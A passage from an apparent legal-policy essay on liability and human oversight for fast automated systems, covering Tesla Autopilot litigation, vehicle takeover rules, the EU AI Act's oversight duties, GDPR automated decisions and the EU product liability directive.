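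This finding does not show that Autopilot switches itself off so that Tesla can blame the driver, though it has encouraged that suspicion. An average from 16 crashes does not show why Autopilot switched off in each one, and a driver's last-moment braking or steering can also switch it off. American rules also require manufacturers to report a serious crash if the system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds, so a late switch-off would not exempt the crash from reporting.

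The drivers were supposed to be watching the road all along, so their time to react began when the hazard came into view. The figure therefore does not show that they had less than a second to react. NHTSA later estimated how long drivers had in 109 crashes.

| How long the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
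| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds, which is ample time for somebody paying attention. Yet in a related set of 135 incidents, 82% of the drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

Tesla's lawyers could use these figures to argue that the drivers were careless, while an injured person's lawyers could argue that Tesla should have expected such carelessness because so many of its customers made the same mistake. The figures cannot show how common the mistake is among all Autopilot users, because drivers who looked up and braked in time had no crash for NHTSA to study. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls that keep drivers attentive.

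### How a jury divided the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla owed its share of that, a little under $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) gives the total against Tesla as $243 million.

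The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked software to prevent Autopilot from being used on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. None of these would have relied on McGee to react in time, and the plaintiffs did not claim that Autopilot should have asked him to take over sooner. The jury also heard arguments about how Tesla had described the product. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Marquette University Law School's account of the ruling that sent the case to trial, gives the example of a 2016 promotional video, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

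Tesla's supporters say the jury blamed the company for one man's recklessness. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) stresses that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by the technology of its time, and the Chamber says the three features were not customary then. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for things that aren't there and get hit from behind.

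The point about the accelerator is good, because a driver who is pressing it has already partly taken over. The point about custom is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a system that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. A precaution can be reasonable before most of an industry adopts it, as radios on tugs were in *The T.J. Hooper*. The plaintiffs still had to persuade the jury that such features would have made a difference to McGee.

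In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit is about $128 million. If it counts the whole $129 million, the limit is $387 million, well above the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

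If the verdict survives, it will show that a manufacturer can owe damages for failing to keep a driver attentive, even when the driver was mostly to blame. A civil jury can divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer by percentage, whereas the criminal court in Arizona could only convict or acquit Vasquez.

### Rules that set a minimum time

Lawmakers have had to be more exact about conditional automation, because a driver who may look away needs to know how quickly she must return her attention to the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the technical conditions for automated lane keeping, in which the car controls its own steering and speed on motorway-type roads. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). The United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, is not one of them. The regulation originally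 allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

Under the regulation, a car that needs the driver to take over issues a "transition demand", which it must make more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. For a predictable event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver does not respond.

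At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual maximum for the manoeuvre, it needs about another 160 metres to stop. Ten seconds would be enough for nearly everyone to take over, though by the earlier estimate about one in a hundred older drivers who were reading would need slightly longer.

The car has to keep driving during the ten seconds the driver has to take over, and if a collision is imminent it must brake or swerve by itself. The UN regulation therefore requires the car to handle emergencies and to act as the backup if the driver does not respond, whereas Uber had relied on a person as the backup in an emergency.

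Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a conditionally automated car to prompt the driver to take over with sufficient time to spare, a standard rather than a fixed number. The driver may turn her attention away from the traffic, but she must remain alert enough to take over without undue delay. She must do so when the car prompts her and, even without a prompt, when she should realise from obvious circumstances, such as a burst tyre, that the system can no longer work as intended.

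Under a standard, a judge can consider whether six seconds was enough in heavy rain for someone who had been working on a laptop, but neither the manufacturer nor the driver can be sure of the answer beforehand. In practice, both approaches can apply to the same system, since a lane-keeping system sold in Germany under the UN regulation must also follow the ten-second rule.

That regulation governs how manufacturers build a car and does not settle whether a driver has committed an offence. Britain has legislated on that question in Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024). It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not doing so. If the vehicle is officially authorised to drive itself with such a person aboard, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from how it drives while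 it is driving itself. Responsibility for the driving passes to the company behind the system, as JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains.

The protection does not cover her own condition, so she can still be guilty of being drunk in charge of the car. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or driving where the system is not authorised if she tampered with the car to make that possible. Vasquez and McGee would not have qualified for it, because both were supposed to be supervising.

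The immunity is also not yet available to anyone. It did not take effect when the Act passed, and the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), updated to June 2026, still includes provisions with no starting date. The provisions that took effect on 15 May 2026 concern permits for automated passenger services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The government says it aims to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

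Until then, Britain has the older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which deals with insurance and depends on an official list of self-driving vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) states that cars approved under the UN regulation should generally qualify for the list, but officials decide case by case. Listing a car does not give its driver the new criminal immunity.

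### When the driver does not respond

Suppose the 2024 Act is fully in force and a woman is reading in an authorised car when the car issues a valid demand, giving her ten seconds to take over.

| What happens | Can she be guilty of a driving offence? |
|---|---|
| After six seconds, the car breaks the speed limit while still driving itself | No |
| After eight seconds she takes over, but cannot correct a swerve that the car has begun | Only if she drives less well than a careful and competent driver would in that situation |
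| After fourteen seconds she has not responded, and the car breaks the speed limit | Generally yes |
| The same, but only because the car broke the rules on what it must do when nobody takes over | No |

*Criminal liability for vehicle use* contains no separate offence of ignoring a demand to take over. Once the time allowed for responding ends, the law treats the person who received the demand as the driver again, and she can be guilty of any offence a driver in her position would be guilty of. If the car stops safely on the hard shoulder, there may be nothing to charge her with. If it stops in a traffic lane and a motorcyclist runs into it, a prosecutor could argue that she drove carelessly by doing nothing. Her lawyer could point out that the Act does not treat her as having caused something that the car did by itself.

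The reason she did not respond would matter too. English criminal law generally excuses people who lose consciousness without warning, so a sudden stroke should be a defence. It is much less likely to excuse drivers who fall asleep, because they usually feel tired first. If she missed the demand because she was wearing headphones, she would be at fault. If the warning was too quiet to meet the conditions of the car's authorisation, the demand would not be valid and she would keep her immunity.

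She may have difficulty proving any of this. The Act requires a defendant who relies on the immunity to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If she says instead that the car mishandled her failure to respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, the best evidence is in the car's records, and the company that made the system may prefer the fault to be hers. The Vehicle Certification Agency therefore asks manufacturers how people can download the data from a lane-keeping system and how long the system keeps it.

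If the driver had ten seconds' warning and failed to take over, her negligence would usually be easy to show in a civil claim. She had agreed to be available, nearly everyone can respond in that time, and the sudden-emergency doctrine would hardly help her, because she should have expected a request to take over. If the request came two seconds before a collision, she could fairly argue that no reasonable driver who was allowed to read could have understood the road and acted so quickly, and the court would have to look at the manufacturer's choices instead.

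The British rules also give drivers a reason to delay taking control. A driver who takes over after three seconds becomes responsible for her driving from then on, while one who waits the full ten seconds remains protected until then. The Act weakens this incentive by continuing to protect a driver who takes over early from the consequences of what the car had already done, as long as she then drives carefully. But a cautious lawyer might still advise her to watch the road and wait until the ten seconds are almost over before taking the wheel.

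## Laws that require a human overseer

Under the UN regulation, a driver normally gets at least ten seconds to take over. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of many other automated systems, including those used for credit scoring and screening job applicants, but it sets no minimum time. Article 14 requires developers ("providers" in the Act) to build these systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 covers what deployers must do when they use them.

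Both articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and many of the fastest systems fall outside that class. Annex III, one of the lists that define the class, includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that a system is not high-risk if fraud detection is its main intended use. A bank can therefore block a suspicious card payment within milliseconds without having to provide an overseer under Article 14. Annex III does not list securities trading, and the Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle legislation.

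Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing their wording. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without an Article 14 overseer, unless the system's design changed significantly.

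One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The Act presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covered quality management. The standard on human oversight was still in development.

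### A loan refused in 300 milliseconds

Suppose a shopper at an online checkout asks to pay for a €900 washing machine in instalments. A lender's AI system evaluates her creditworthiness and refuses her within 300 milliseconds. The system handles 100 applications a minute and normally refuses 30 of them. It is high-risk because it evaluates creditworthiness and is not used to detect fraud.

The European Commission's *Article 14* first requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. For a lender, the main risk is discrimination. Under the third paragraph, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the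 deployer to carry out, or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the developer must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers can do most of these things before or after the 300 milliseconds, but almost none of them during that time.

| What overseers must be able to do | What that could mean for the lender |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor how it works | Watch the refusal rate and investigate sudden changes |
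| Remain aware of automation bias | Question the system's result when a customer complains |
| Interpret the output correctly | Read a record of what counted against the applicant |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Send some kinds of application to staff, or offer a loan that the system refused |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch it off and let staff handle new applications |

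Monitoring can work well even though nobody sees the individual decisions. Suppose a faulty update at ten in the morning raises the refusal rate from 30% to 45%. Over the next five minutes, the system refuses about 225 of 500 applicants instead of 150. Chance alone would rarely change the number of refusals by more than 30, so an overseer with a simple chart could tell that something had broken. If she stopped the system then, about 75 people would have been refused a loan because of the fault, compared with 1,800 if nobody noticed until noon.

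The chart would not help a shopper whom the system refused because it confused her with someone of the same name, since her refusal would be one of the usual 30 that minute. Someone would have to look at her application to discover the mistake.

### What the lender must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, here the lender. The lender must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is involved in decisions about them.

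It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately.

The requirement of authority may be the most useful of these, because having to find a director before pressing the stop button lengthens the oversight cycle. But Article 26 does not specify how many overseers a deployer needs or how quickly they must act. The lender could assign one employee to a system that makes 144,000 decisions a day, but would then have to argue that one was enough. If the lender is a regulated bank, it meets the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law, but it must still assign competent overseers.

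The lender could also make shoppers wait for human approval, an option people tend to overlook when they call such approval impossible. If an employee needed three minutes for each application and cost €30 an hour, each check would cost €1.50. The lender would need 300 people at work at any moment, or 90 if they checked only refusals. That might be bad for business, but a loan does not have to be instant. Requiring a person to approve emergency braking would defeat its purpose, because the car has to brake immediately.

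### Human intervention after the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already binds the lender. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

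Article 22 of the GDPR does not require the human to act before the decision takes effect. The GDPR normally gives a company up to a month to tell someone what it has done about their request. Article 22 also has no exception for fraud detection, so it can cover a blocked payment if the effect is serious enough. Freezing the account that receives someone's salary probably meets that threshold, while declining a card payment for a coffee probably does not.

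A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to explain her score, but it gave her only a general outline of its method and withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

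The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give the woman a detailed explanation, and the bank probably could not have given her one. In 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month, the EU court ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision.

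The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to disguise an automated decision by having a person nominally approve it. It also moves the legally important moment back to when the agency calculates the score, which may leave time to correct a mistake before a lender acts on it. But the court did not specify how much reliance is "strong", so a bank whose staff depart from the score in one case out of ten could still argue that they make the decisions.

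Whether later review helps depends on what has happened in the meantime. If an employee reverses the refusal the next day, the shopper can still buy the washing machine. If a fraud system blocks a traveller's only card at midnight and her hotel turns her away, an employee who unblocks it at nine is too late to get her the room for that night. The review may still correct the data that caused the block, which could prevent another one, and it may produce evidence for a claim. Review is most useful when the harm is continuing, as with a frozen account, because the intervention window is still open.

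### Whether people can do what these laws ask

Ben Green examined more than 40 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Drawing on research into how people use algorithmic advice, including evidence of automation bias, he concluded that people cannot perform the oversight the policies assign to them, so the policies legitimize faulty systems without fixing them. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that its use is justified and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit their case for public review.

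The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar view, though it was not interpreting the law. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists wrong assumptions about oversight, including that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, that automation does not influence human judgment, that overseers have real authority, and that people and machines work better together.

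The evidence for these points varies in quality. The assumption about human judgment conflicts with an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The example about authority is less direct because it involved a failure of institutions, not an operator who was afraid to override a result. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an advisory group had no power to change it. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are an awkward example of people and machines working badly together, because Boeing had not told pilots about the flight-control software before the first crash.

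Most of this research concerns people who had time to think. The radiologists could have looked at the image again, so more time would not necessarily have solved the problem. When a system acts within milliseconds, the more basic problem is that nobody has time to intervene. The EDPS regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind because a person can step in before the output takes effect, but nobody can do that with the lender's system.

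Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process without deciding what the person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They base this on existing laws and on engineering research into how people work with machines. They recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system, as American law does to some extent for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

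They distinguish several roles, including correcting errors, keeping a system going when something breaks, giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, slowing a process down and helping people deal with the machine. The lender's overseer could not correct a refusal before it took effect, and slowing the process would remove the speed the lender is selling. She could still explain a refusal, listen to the shopper and reverse the result, because she can do those tasks after the decision. A law that specified those tasks would be easier to obey and enforce than one that only required a human.

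Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. The final Act is open to much the same criticism, since Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but does not require them to examine any particular share of decisions. It does at least say that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and it requires the developer to make oversight possible.

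The developer's duty matters because AI companies may avoid liability for harm their systems cause, as Charlotte Tschider warns in *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024). People at these companies choose the data, design, tests and updates, but negligence and product liability law, together with contracts that limit liability, can protect the companies. A human in the loop makes liability easier to avoid, because the company can point to the user who had the final say. That user may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Tschider would focus instead on the people outside the loop who built the system. Her argument is based on legal doctrine, so it shows how a company could use an overseer to avoid liability, but not how often companies succeed.

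Article 14 weakens the developer's protection from liability, because a developer that gives overseers no usable information or controls has broken its own duty. But it may also give the developer a new defence. A developer that supplies a detailed manual, a dashboard and a stop button can argue that it did everything the Act required and that the lender's staff failed to use these tools.

### Overseeing the system instead of each decision

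Many of these criticisms are weaker if the law allows people to oversee a system through its design, its limits and its overall results. A lender's staff would then decide which applications the system may handle, limit what it may do, monitor the refusal rate, examine samples of its decisions and change the system when the results were bad. They would not have to judge each loan.

The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, accepts that a person often cannot take part in every decision. Yet for high-risk uses it usually recommends that someone validate each action, even when there are many, and it advises against relying on review afterwards because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. In one example, a doctor must approve each dose that an AI system proposes for a patient's insulin pump. That would not work for the automated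 pumps already in use, many of which adjust the dose every five minutes.

The wording of Article 14 supports the broader reading better than the Spanish guide suggests. Its first paragraph refers to the period during which a system is in use, not to each decision, and its fourth qualifies its list with "as appropriate and proportionate". The fifth paragraph is the best evidence. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally forbids the deployer to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers could have required approval before each act for other systems too, but did not. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also mentions "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Recitals are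 not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

However, the text requires that people be able to oversee the system during use, so a developer that tested it thoroughly, set sensible limits and then left it alone would not comply. Overseers must also be able to override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". The lender therefore needs a way to reopen an individual shopper's refusal, as well as a chart of the totals.

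The duty is hard to apply to a system that can do irreparable harm with a single output. Article 14(2) requires oversight to prevent or minimise risk, and the deployer could argue that stopping the system after its first failure minimises it. An injured person could reply that nobody "effectively" oversees a system that can kill before anyone notices a fault. That reply is stronger if the deployer could have added a pause, and weaker if a pause would be dangerous, as with emergency braking. No court has decided the point because the duty does not yet apply.

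Courts and authorities will also need a way to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists with costly experiments that test how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but not that anyone would press it in time. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce wrong outputs in a test environment to see whether people catch them. The lender could adapt this by running simulated applications through a faulty version and timing how long its overseer takes to stop it. This would measure the oversight cycle directly, and a court could compare the result with the harm the system can do in that time.

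### Suing over missing oversight

The AI Act does not give an injured person a right to damages. Once the high-risk rules apply, the shopper can complain to an authority and, for many decisions, demand an explanation from the deployer. The authority can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower), but the shopper receives none of the fine.

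In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have helped the shopper. Under certain conditions, it would have let a court presume that a breach of the AI Act's duties, including the duty to design for effective oversight, had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so she has to rely on national law. In Germany, for example, a person can claim compensation from someone who breaks a statute intended to protect her. Lawyers can still dispute whether Articles 14 and 26 are statutes of that kind, and this matters because German negligence law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. In other countries, a court might treat the missing overseer as evidence of carelessness.

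She would also have to prove causation, and her claim could fail on the timing condition. Suppose the lender assigned nobody to watch its system on the morning of the faulty update. If the system refused her at 10:02, a competent overseer would not yet have recognised the fault, so the lender's breach did not cause the refusal. If it refused her at noon, she could show causation, because a competent overseer would have stopped the system well before then.

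Even at noon, the chance that the fault caused her refusal is only one in three, because the faulty system refuses 45 applicants a minute and 30 of them would have been refused anyway. For stronger evidence, she needs someone to run her application through the earlier version of the system. The logs that Article 26 requires would help with that if the lender has kept them and she asks within the six-month retention period.

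The GDPR provides a more direct route, because Article 82 entitles a person to compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. The company escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must prove harm as well as a breach, but that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. If the lender ignored the shopper's request for human intervention, she could claim for any resulting harm, such as the higher interest she paid on another loan while she waited.

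The traveller with the blocked card has a weaker claim. Article 14 does not cover the bank's fraud system, and one night without a card may not be significant enough for Article 22. Even if it is, the bank could have respected her right to human intervention by unblocking the card at nine. To recover the cost of the night, she would probably need to show that the bank broke its contract, or that it was careless in setting up the system or in leaving nobody to answer her at midnight.

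## Liability without proof of fault

If the bank were strictly liable for what its fraud system does, the stranded traveller would have to prove only her loss and that the system caused it. She would not have to show that anyone was careless, so it would not matter what the bank's staff knew or whether anyone could have unblocked the card in time. Strict liability therefore looks like the natural rule for machines that act before people can react. Its effect on how much companies use such machines also gives it an economic advantage.

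### Care and the amount of use

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that the two rules can lead a company to take the same care but do different amounts of a risky activity. Suppose a company flies delivery drones, and one flight in 1,000 swerves into something on the ground before anyone can stop it, causing $10,000 of damage. That averages $10 a flight. A better sensor costs $3 a flight and reduces the average damage to $4. Before paying for sensors or damage, the company earns $12 a flight on busy routes and $5 on quiet ones, and it can make 1,000 flights of each kind a day.

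| Each day | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flights | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Damage to other people | $20,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Company's profit | $17,000 | $11,000 | $5,000 |
| Profit minus unpaid damage | −$3,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

The sensor costs $3 a flight and prevents $6 of damage, so under the Hand formula a company without it is negligent. Once the company has the sensor, it owes nothing under negligence and makes a $2 profit on each quiet flight, even though the flight does $4 of damage to others. Under strict liability, the sensor and the damage together cost the company $7 a flight, so it gives up the quiet routes.

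A court applying negligence could in theory find that a flight was not worth making, but courts rarely do this because they would have to know what each flight was worth. The company does know, and strict liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to take precautions that a court can't easily see, such as simulating more unusual situations before release. The amount of use matters a great deal with fast software, because a program can act a million times a day at almost no extra cost.

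### Software under the EU's new directive

The European Union has had a directive on defective products since 1985. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. (The original text would have started a day later, but Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that a correction changed the date.)

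Suppose a woman in Hamburg buys an AI agent in January 2027 to sort the files on her home computer, and the developer updates it in March. In April the agent deletes 20,000 family photographs in three seconds. She pays a specialist €1,800 to recover most of them.

Under the directive, the agent is a product whether it runs on her computer or on the developer's servers, and the developer is its manufacturer. She can claim for the destruction of private data. She must prove the damage, that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer can't exclude or limit this liability in its terms of service. The directive does not cover open-source software that people supply outside a business, and it does not treat information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product.

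Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's introduction, a warning cannot make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A warning in the developer's manual that agents sometimes behave unexpectedly would therefore not be a defence by itself. If the agent had asked for permission and the user had clicked "approve" without reading, the court could take into account that such lapses of concentration are foreseeable. It could also reduce her compensation if she was at fault.

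This liability is less strict than it sounds because it requires a defect. A court can hardly decide how much safety to expect without considering what the developer could have built, such as a delay before permanent deletion. The photographs are an easy case because people don't expect a filing program to destroy what it files. The doctor's tool that is wrong in 1% of cases is harder. A misdiagnosed patient would call it defective, but a maker that had published the error rate would answer that the public is entitled to expect only 99% accuracy. If the court agreed with the maker, the patient would be no better off than under negligence.

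A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The March update matters because the directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The developer controls the agent for as long as it can send updates. A large enough change, whether from an update or the system's own learning, makes the system count as a new product from the day of the change. Software that went on sale before December 2026 could therefore arguably come under the new rules later.

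AI developers might still have the defence that a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect. A developer could argue that nobody knows how to find such a flaw inside a neural network. The customer could answer that running the agent on a copy of a disk would have revealed the flaw without understanding the network. Member states may also abolish this defence in some circumstances, and Finland intends to keep its existing exclusion of the defence, according to Lanphear and colleagues.

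### Proving what happened in three seconds

The customer was making dinner when the agent deleted her photographs, so the best evidence is in the developer's records. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the directive lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and present it in a form she can understand. The court must protect trade secrets, but can do so by restricting who sees them. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

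She may not need the records, because the court also presumes a defect if she shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes, and an agent that deletes photographs instead of sorting them seems similar. She can also show that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A product that cannot keep the logs the law requires would break such a rule, and one that fails to meet the AI Act's oversight duties might too, once they apply.

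If a defect is established and typically causes that kind of damage, the court also presumes that it caused the damage. A more general presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, as it might if the agent had deleted only some photographs, in a pattern that could have come from a misunderstood instruction. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or its effect is likely, and does not have to explain how the agent works inside. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the claimant's cloud storage service deleted the files.

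Companies consider the general presumption the most threatening. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked for official guidance on it. Lanphear and colleagues, writing for defence lawyers, are particularly concerned that Finland and Sweden have drafted versions without the word "excessive". Their concern about consistency is reasonable, since the directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text. But a claimant who never saw the act, and whose opponent holds all the records, needs some help of this kind.

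### The losses it leaves out

| What an automated system does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg | Yes, including lost wages |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because she used the data for work |
| A robot wrecks a machine that a company owns | No, because only people can claim |
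| A lender's system refuses someone a loan because of her ethnicity | No, because discrimination alone is not covered |
| A trading program crashes the price at which an investor sells | No, because he has lost only money |

The last exclusion, for purely financial loss, matters most for the fastest systems. A trading firm that builds a program for its own use counts as a manufacturer under the directive, so the investor might be able to identify a defendant and even show a defect, but could not claim for financial loss alone. The same exclusion would bar claims for most of the harm that chatbots, lenders' systems and payment agents cause. The directive does help people with small claims for damaged belongings, who no longer have to bear the first €500 themselves, as Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

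An injured person also needs a national law that puts the directive into effect. In September 2026, Lanphear and colleagues counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release about the governing coalition's consumer policy. Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December. A directive doesn't by itself bind private companies, so an Austrian customer who lost her photographs later that month would have to rely on existing Austrian law. Judges would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed.

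### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, a withdrawn companion proposal for claims outside product liability, would have helped the refused shopper. It would not have introduced strict liability. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed causation and ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of people discriminated against by a recruitment system, who would have found it simpler to sue. An investor would have benefited only where national law already allowed claims for purely financial loss.

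The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It gave formal notice on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). Her argument is odd, because without the directive claimants have to use 27 national laws on fault, which are hardly more uniform.

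### Design defects in the United States

American manufacturers are strictly liable for harm caused by a product that leaves the factory different from its design, such as a van with faulty brakes. Software copies rarely differ from the original, so a claim about software usually concerns its design. In many states, the plaintiff must then show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. This test is close to negligence because it compares costs and risks.

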